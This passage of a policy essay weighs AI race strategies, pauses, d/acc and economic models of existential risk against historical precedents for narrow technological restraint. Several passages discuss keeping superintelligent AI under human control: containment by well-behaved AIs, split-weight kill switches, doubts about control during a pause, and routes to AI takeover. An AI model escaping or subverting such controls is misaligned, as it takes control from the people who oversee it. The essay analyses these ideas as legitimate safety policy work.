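Buterin (2026) entered the argument on November 28 with *Contra Scott on SURA*, which uses Alexander's earlier writing against him. In a 2017 essay, Alexander had called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for everyone. Buterin derives a rule from this: people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way.

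Plan C fails the rule because any laboratory can believe that it is the careful one. If three laboratories believe this, each speeds up to stay ahead of two competitors it considers less responsible and takes their speed as proof that it was right to worry. All three reach superintelligence sooner, and none gains time for safety. According to EconoTimes, Buterin also doubts several of the plan's assumptions, including that the leader could keep control under that much pressure.

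Buterin says Plan C amounts to "basically the exact same thing" as a cruder plan for American dominance, since in both the good people hurry to build a dangerous technology before the bad people do. This slightly overstates the similarity, because Alexander wants governments to agree on a pause and a nationalist who wants to win doesn't. But for someone in Nairobi or Jakarta, the difference depends on whether a foreign company keeps a promise that no court can enforce. According to EconoTimes, Buterin also worries that the laboratories' plans to share AI's profits would mainly benefit citizens of their own countries and leave most other people without a legal claim.

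Alexander replied on X that he supports bargains in which everyone wins, but that people who try for one and fail shouldn't then press the better side to surrender. In comparisons quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says he hates war but wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert, and wants nuclear disarmament but wouldn't ask one country to disarm alone. Pace responds by imagining a Mexico where drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government. A second group also arms, planning to seize power first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward the second group or arrest it too.

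The Ukrainian comparison fits if the main danger is that the wrong side wins. Pace's comparison fits better if the danger is what both sides are building, because even a careful laboratory's superintelligence might kill everyone, a risk that a Ukrainian victory doesn't pose. Nuclear weapons fall in between. They can deter an enemy without being used, but Plan C works only if somebody eventually turns the superintelligence on.

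Buterin's objection applies even if the laboratories are sincere, since three sincere laboratories would still race. Alexander argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) against the theory that companies warn about extinction to keep out competitors. He points out that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that in a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. He is probably right about the companies' motives.

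The most serious problem with Plan C may be that the careful companies' lead over their rivals is too short for the safety work. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic will likely have less than a month of lead left by the time it needs that lead. Kokotajlo expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. If both are roughly right, the lead would run out before the work was done, and a company that paused anyway would fall behind. Irving's conditional pause has the same weakness if rivals don't join it, but it gives them a chance to join.

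It is also unclear who would be in charge if Plan C succeeded. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews proposals for keeping humans in control of superintelligent AIs. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, for instance, wants well-behaved AIs to stay far enough ahead of badly behaved ones to contain them. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from not building superintelligence, every plan he knows of hands control to the AIs, is at least as bad as doing that, or would not last long. His conclusion counts against Plan C and against the hope that a balance among many AIs will leave humans in charge.

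### Where defense needs a center

Decentralization and defense support each other when a defense can spread without helping attackers. If 50 laboratories can make a vaccine, a fire at one of them or a corrupt minister can't stop the supply. If five teams each write their own software for a network, a bug in one version doesn't bring the network down. Most of the projects Balvi has funded are defenses of this kind, for which Buterin can promise protection without giving a few people control.

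Protection and decentralization conflict when a defense depends on withholding something from people. Someone has to decide who learns of a software flaw before the patch is ready, which DNA orders a supplier should refuse, and whether a model is too dangerous to publish. Much of this conflict is temporary. Once people have installed the patch, the tool that found the flaw can be released to everyone, and openness again helps defenders more than secrecy does. A rule that held back the weights of only the most dangerous models for a year would keep most of the benefits of open weights. Somebody would still have to choose the models, and a year wouldn't be long enough for abilities that never get an adequate defense.

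Buterin himself now proposes some central control over superintelligence. His soft pause depends on three international bodies. In November he also suggested what EconoTimes calls a "transparent sandbox", in which several jurisdictions would each physically hold part of a model's weights. If three countries each held a third of the model's layers, every answer would have to pass through all three, and any country could stop the model by disconnecting its own machines. The model would run more slowly, and the scheme would fail if one country stole the other two parts. The three governments could also conspire against everyone else.

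Still, dividing central authority so that no one can use it alone is a better answer to Bostrom than promising pure decentralization, because it accepts that some dangers need a central authority. Ordinary constitutions divide control of armies in the same way. This approach suits a superintelligence, which for now needs large and visible data centers, but it would do nothing about a bomb that anyone could make from glass and metal.

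## Whether restraint on some technologies leads to general stasis

An authority that can switch off most of the world's AI processors might use that power too broadly, or for too long. Accelerationists expect it to, and they fear the result would be stasis, a general halt or severe slowing of technological change that goes well beyond the technologies people were afraid of. Buterin thinks people can hold back a few dangerous things and hurry the rest along. His program is coherent only if three claims are true:

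- Holding back one technology is different from holding back technology in general.
- People can hold it back without losing much of anything else.
- The restraint will stay confined to that technology as the years pass.

It is easy to show that restraining some technologies is different from restraining technology in general. Since the 1980s, international agreement has allowed only two laboratories at a time, one American and one Russian, to keep live smallpox virus, and virology has flourished anyway. But hardly any researchers need live smallpox virus. The other two claims are empirical, and they can be true of smallpox without being true of AI.

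### Risks that grow while people wait

Some risks continue for as long as people live with a technology: a nuclear war could start in any year that countries have nuclear weapons. Other risks come from a single step, such as turning on the first machine that could escape human control. Delaying such a step reduces its risk only if people use the time to make it safer, and the continuing risks add up in the meantime.

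To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that nuclear war, engineered plagues and similar threats carry a 0.2% risk of ending civilization each year. Suppose also that building superintelligence carries a one-time risk of 10%, and that a superintelligence that turned out well would remove the annual risk. Delaying superintelligence by five years then adds about one percentage point of risk (1 − 0.998<sup>5</sup>). If survival is all that matters, the delay is worthwhile only if the time is used to cut the one-time risk by more than about a point, for example through safety research that lowers it from 10% to 8%.

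Better defenses change both figures. Suppose vaccines, air filters and secure software halve the continuing risk and also block some routes to an AI takeover, lowering the one-time risk to 7%. Suppose also that five years of safety research would still remove a fifth of the remaining one-time risk.

| Chance that civilization survives | Go ahead now | Wait five years |
|---|---|---|
| Without better defenses | 90.0% | 91.1% |
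| With better defenses | 93.0% | 93.9% |

Defenses reduce the harm from waiting, but they also leave less one-time risk for the delay to remove, so the delay becomes slightly less valuable. With these numbers, the defenses do more good than the delay. In practice the choice is less clear-cut, because people may need the delay to build the defenses.

Delaying a technology is dangerous only to the extent that the technology would have protected people. If superintelligence would leave the continuing risk at 0.2% a year, delaying it would add nothing to that risk. Stasis is therefore much worse than a halt to AI alone, because it also delays vaccines, sensors and everything else that might lower the continuing risk. If the risk stayed at 0.2% a year forever, civilization would have only an even chance of lasting another 350 years.

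### Models of growth and survival

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) built an economic model of this idea in *Existential Risk and Growth*. (Buterin rejected the plan for an American lead in AI proposed by Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.) In the simplest version, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is, and the risk accumulated over time determines the chance of survival. Faster progress reduces the accumulated risk because people spend less time at each level of technology.

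If the yearly risk of catastrophe never falls toward zero, cumulative risk grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain, however fast technology develops. If the yearly risk does fall toward zero, faster development improves the odds of survival. A permanent halt is the worst choice because people would live with today's risk until a catastrophe occurred. Returning to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help either, since it would mostly mean living through the nuclear standoffs again.

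The yearly risk might fall as people get richer, because an extra dollar then matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible government gives up more consumption for safety. Risk first rises and then falls, much as pollution has in many countries. Whether it falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Long-term survival is possible only if γ is above 1; otherwise catastrophe is certain in the end, even with well-chosen policies.

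Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with γ at 1.5 and a risk of 0.1% a year today, which gives civilization a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden leap of ten years' progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year standstill would lower it by about as much. Permanent stasis is therefore fatal in this model, but temporary stasis lowers the odds of survival fairly little. Cutting a one-time AI risk from 10% to 9% would improve the odds about as much as the ten-year leap.

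The result also applies only when all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more good than speeding up or slowing down everything. They give an example in which safety measures improve with time, not with technology, and faster progress lowers the chance of survival to zero. This resembles Nielsen's worry that institutions don't speed up when science does.

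For one-time risks, the effect of speed on total risk depends on how it changes the danger of each step. If each step stays equally dangerous, people run the same risks sooner and the total doesn't change. If doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, people face four times the risk for half as long, so the total doubles. If doubling the pace raises the yearly risk by only 41%, the total falls by 29%. A race between AI laboratories that cut short their safety tests looks more like the case in which the total doubles.

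The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the paper, goes too far in taking this as an argument for putting caution into "steering and reinforcement, not in braking". In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner denied that they were arguing against regulating the use of risky technologies. Their main results assume that governments regulate well, and they ended by supporting measures against risk that are "sufficiently targeted" and do little to slow general progress. This is close to what Buterin wants and fits poorly with Andreessen's manifesto, which they mention as possibly expressing the opposite view.

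In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept to get richer. A year of life for an American is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. If AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use, people should keep using it until that multiple rises to 10, the ratio of growth to risk.

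If γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly with income that people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the AI carries a 2% risk each year, the ratio of the growth rate to the annual risk is only 5, and they should never start.

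Jones also considers a single gamble. With γ at 2, people should accept a risk of at most 4.9% in exchange for 10% growth. Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because someone who already lives well gains little from more money. But if AI also halved death rates, people should accept a 29% risk, because they would be taking on one risk of death to reduce another.

If ordinary medicine halved death rates without superintelligence, the acceptable risk in the same formula would drop to about 4%. This matters for d/acc because it means that progress in other fields weakens the case for gambling on AI. Stasis in medicine would leave people with more reason to gamble. Jones leaves out safety research, which could justify waiting by lowering the risk. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks extinction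 is worse should accept less risk than he calculates.

### The people who die during a delay

In 2002 Bostrom proposed delaying dangerous technologies, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. He counts only the interests of people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, so that they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Building it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

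That doesn't settle when to build it. Bostrom treats 40 remaining years of life as a one-in-40 chance of dying each year. If the risk from AI is 10%, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it cuts that risk by more than two percentage points, over ten times the cut needed if only the survival of civilization mattered. The actual share of people who die each year is closer to one in 130, which lowers the threshold to about 0.7 points. Even so, the five-year delay in the earlier example would leave people alive today worse off, because it cut the risk by only two points in total.

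In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the actual system. This plan works only if developers can keep the system under control during the pause, which MIRI doubts.

He assumes in his calculations that superintelligence would bring rejuvenation to everyone soon after its release. If the treatments took 20 years to test and manufacture, many of the people who died during a five-year delay would have died anyway. He also leaves out future generations, and someone who counts them would accept a long delay for a small cut in the risk of extinction.

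Bostrom also finds that better medicine reduces the harm of waiting for superintelligence. If deaths from aging were going to fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would harm people about as much as a wait of less than ten years does now. So the harm to people from holding back superintelligence depends greatly on whether medical research continues at full speed.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general objection to strong precaution in 2003. A rule against anything with a plausible route to catastrophe also forbids waiting, because waiting could lead to deaths in a plague that a better AI would have stopped. The rule therefore forbids every option, and Sunstein thinks it seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. This objection defeats the strictest versions of precaution, but not an approach that compares the risks on both sides.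 It also applies to Andreessen, who counts the deaths that delay would cause but not those that haste might cause. Sunstein later defended a narrower kind of precaution, against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

### What happened to earlier restraints

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of restraint that stayed narrow. Governments listed particular chemicals and set dates for phasing them out. They exempted uses with no workable alternative, including asthma inhalers, and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. Refrigerators kept running on substitutes. Scientists could check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of a banned chemical. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

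Governments did extend the protocol in 2016 to some of the substitutes, which don't damage the ozone layer but warm the climate. They used a separate agreement on another named group of chemicals, and air conditioning has continued to spread.

In 1974 molecular biologists paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, after Paul Berg and other prominent researchers asked them to. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the experiments under safety measures that matched the danger, and the US government issued detailed rules the next year. The rules were sometimes a burden. In 1978 a Harvard team had to go to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, Britain's center for research on biological weapons, to try to clone the human insulin gene.

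Officials began relaxing the rules within about three years, as experience accumulated without accidents. American regulators approved insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982, so the restraint can't have delayed it by much. It helped that many of the people who wrote the rules wanted to get back to work, though that is also a reason to wonder whether the rules were strict enough. But European governments later blocked approvals of new genetically modified crops, from 1998 to 2004, for reasons that had little to do with the dangers discussed at Asilomar.

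Accelerationists often cite nuclear power as a precedent. Regulators intended to make reactors safe rather than to end their use. But they required companies to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", and critics argue that such a rule has no stopping point, since a company that finds a cheaper way to build can then afford another safety measure. American utilities ordered no new reactors for three decades after 1978. The rules were one reason, but demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were high, and companies managed some projects very badly.

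Restraint on nuclear power harmed the public partly by worsening air pollution. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha found that when Germany began closing its reactors in 2011, coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power, and most of the cost came from deaths due to air pollution. Restraint that began with particular hazards also ended up blocking safer reactor designs. But computing and biotechnology boomed during the same decades, so it didn't bring general stasis.

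The newest case is mirror life. The proteins in every known organism are built from molecules of one handedness, like a set of left-handed gloves. Chemists can already make some of the mirror-image molecules, and may one day be able to build a whole bacterium from them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working toward mirror cells, called on researchers not to create such bacteria and on funders not to pay for the work. Immune systems might fail to recognize mirror bacteria, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them, so they might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them.

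Mirror bacteria could become one of the recipes for ruin that Nielsen calls "dominant", meaning extremely hard to defend against whatever else people have built. Restraint sacrifices little here because nobody sells mirror bacteria and the scientists thought they were at least ten years away. The scientists also wanted work on mirror-image drugs to continue. A mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, is a harder case because it could produce such drugs cheaply but would also be a big step toward a mirror cell. After only two years, it is too early to know whether the restraint will hold or spread.

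Where restrictions stayed narrow, people could identify precisely what was dangerous, and someone with influence wanted related work to continue. Chemical companies wanted to sell substitutes, and biologists wanted to finish their experiments. Reactor builders also wanted to continue, but officials got much more blame for an accident than for a reactor that was never built. No rule can ensure that someone will defend related work, but lawmakers can require regular reviews, which make restrictions easier to loosen.

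### Fencing off AI

Governments phased out ozone-destroying chemicals without giving up refrigeration, so the mathematician John von Neumann went too far when he wrote in 1955, in a passage Nielsen quotes, that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the ...". AI fits his description much better, because a laboratory can use the same processors to design a drug, answer customers' questions or train a more dangerous model. AI also speeds up research in other fields, so a broad restriction on it would slow medicine and materials science even if no one intended that. Buterin's soft pause has this problem, because it would stop locked industrial processors whatever people were using them for.

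A rule about how companies use their processors could do less damage. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing among customers, research on stronger AI and research on safety. The scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. In one policy, the laboratory first devotes all its computing to safety, then follows its usual path of development while still using every spare processor for safety. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%. Customers get nothing for two years but lose only 13% of the value they would have received over five years, because most of that value comes later. If safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, another policy reduces this loss to about 4%.

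These losses are small for such a large gain in safety, but they depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. To keep the monthly risk below the limit in the scenario, researchers must make the final model about 57 times safer, which takes nearly six halvings of the risk. At 2.9 months per halving, with every processor used for safety research, that takes about 17 months. If research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, longer than the 30 that Gan allows before a rival might catch up. Without productive research, slowing down only prolongs people's exposure to models that are already dangerous.

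An inspector would also have to tell the different uses apart, which is much harder than checking a refrigerator for banned chemicals. The same coding assistant may serve a bank and help write the next model's training software on the same day.

Keeping the restraint narrow for long may be harder still. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a job that takes thousands of processors today will need only one in about five years. A fixed limit would therefore stop working, which was Buterin's objection to California's SB 1047. A limit that was lowered to keep pace would have to cover smaller and smaller machines, until inspectors were checking university departments and then homes.

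The alternative is to restrict ideas. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a ban that also covers research on better AI algorithms. Enforcing it would require policing a large part of computer science, which goes far beyond anything in the Montreal Protocol. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly under a ban, so the limit might hold for longer than five years. But a permanent restraint on AI would probably have to spread unless algorithms stopped improving. A restraint that lasts a year or two would not.

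However, Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium might harden "into a de facto permaban", one of more than a dozen ways he lists in which a pause could go wrong. Others include a pause that exempts the military and so moves AI work there, and a strong system of control that outlives its purpose. Buterin's design risks prolonging a pause because the processors stay off until all three international bodies sign. Chips that unlocked after two years unless all three bodies agreed to an extension would reverse that default. But laboratories could then wait out the pause, and the chips might unlock before the defenses were ready.

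### Putting resilience first

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan worry less about how fast AI improves than about how well institutions can adapt to it. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had grouped AI with transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet rather than treating it as something like a new species. All three expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will determine how soon it changes everyday life. They want several kinds of defense and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected.

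Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down "can buy valuable time", but they object to preserving existing jobs and procedures for their own sake. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars and bans on legal advice from AI. Stasis could therefore result from each profession protecting itself, even without any fear of extinction, and lifting a pause on frontier AI would not prevent it.

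In medicine, for example, optimists say superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and skeptics answer that clinical trials take years however quickly AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the skeptics but think they should go on to ask which parts of the trials could safely go faster. Faster trials would save lives whether or not anyone paused AI, and would also help in a pandemic.

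This is close to Buterin's position, but it puts more emphasis on reforming institutions and less on building tools that work without them. Nobody has to define a forbidden technology, so there is no ban that could spread to other technologies. But slow institutions hurt defenders more than attackers. A hospital needs approval and a budget before it can replace its software, while the criminals of autumn 2026 needed only a cheap model.

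Resilience would also come too late if AI began to improve itself very quickly. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and have started to test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers by leading AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve. This makes sense because an AI that fails in 2026 may pass a year later, and few hospitals or power companies could become much more resilient in that time.
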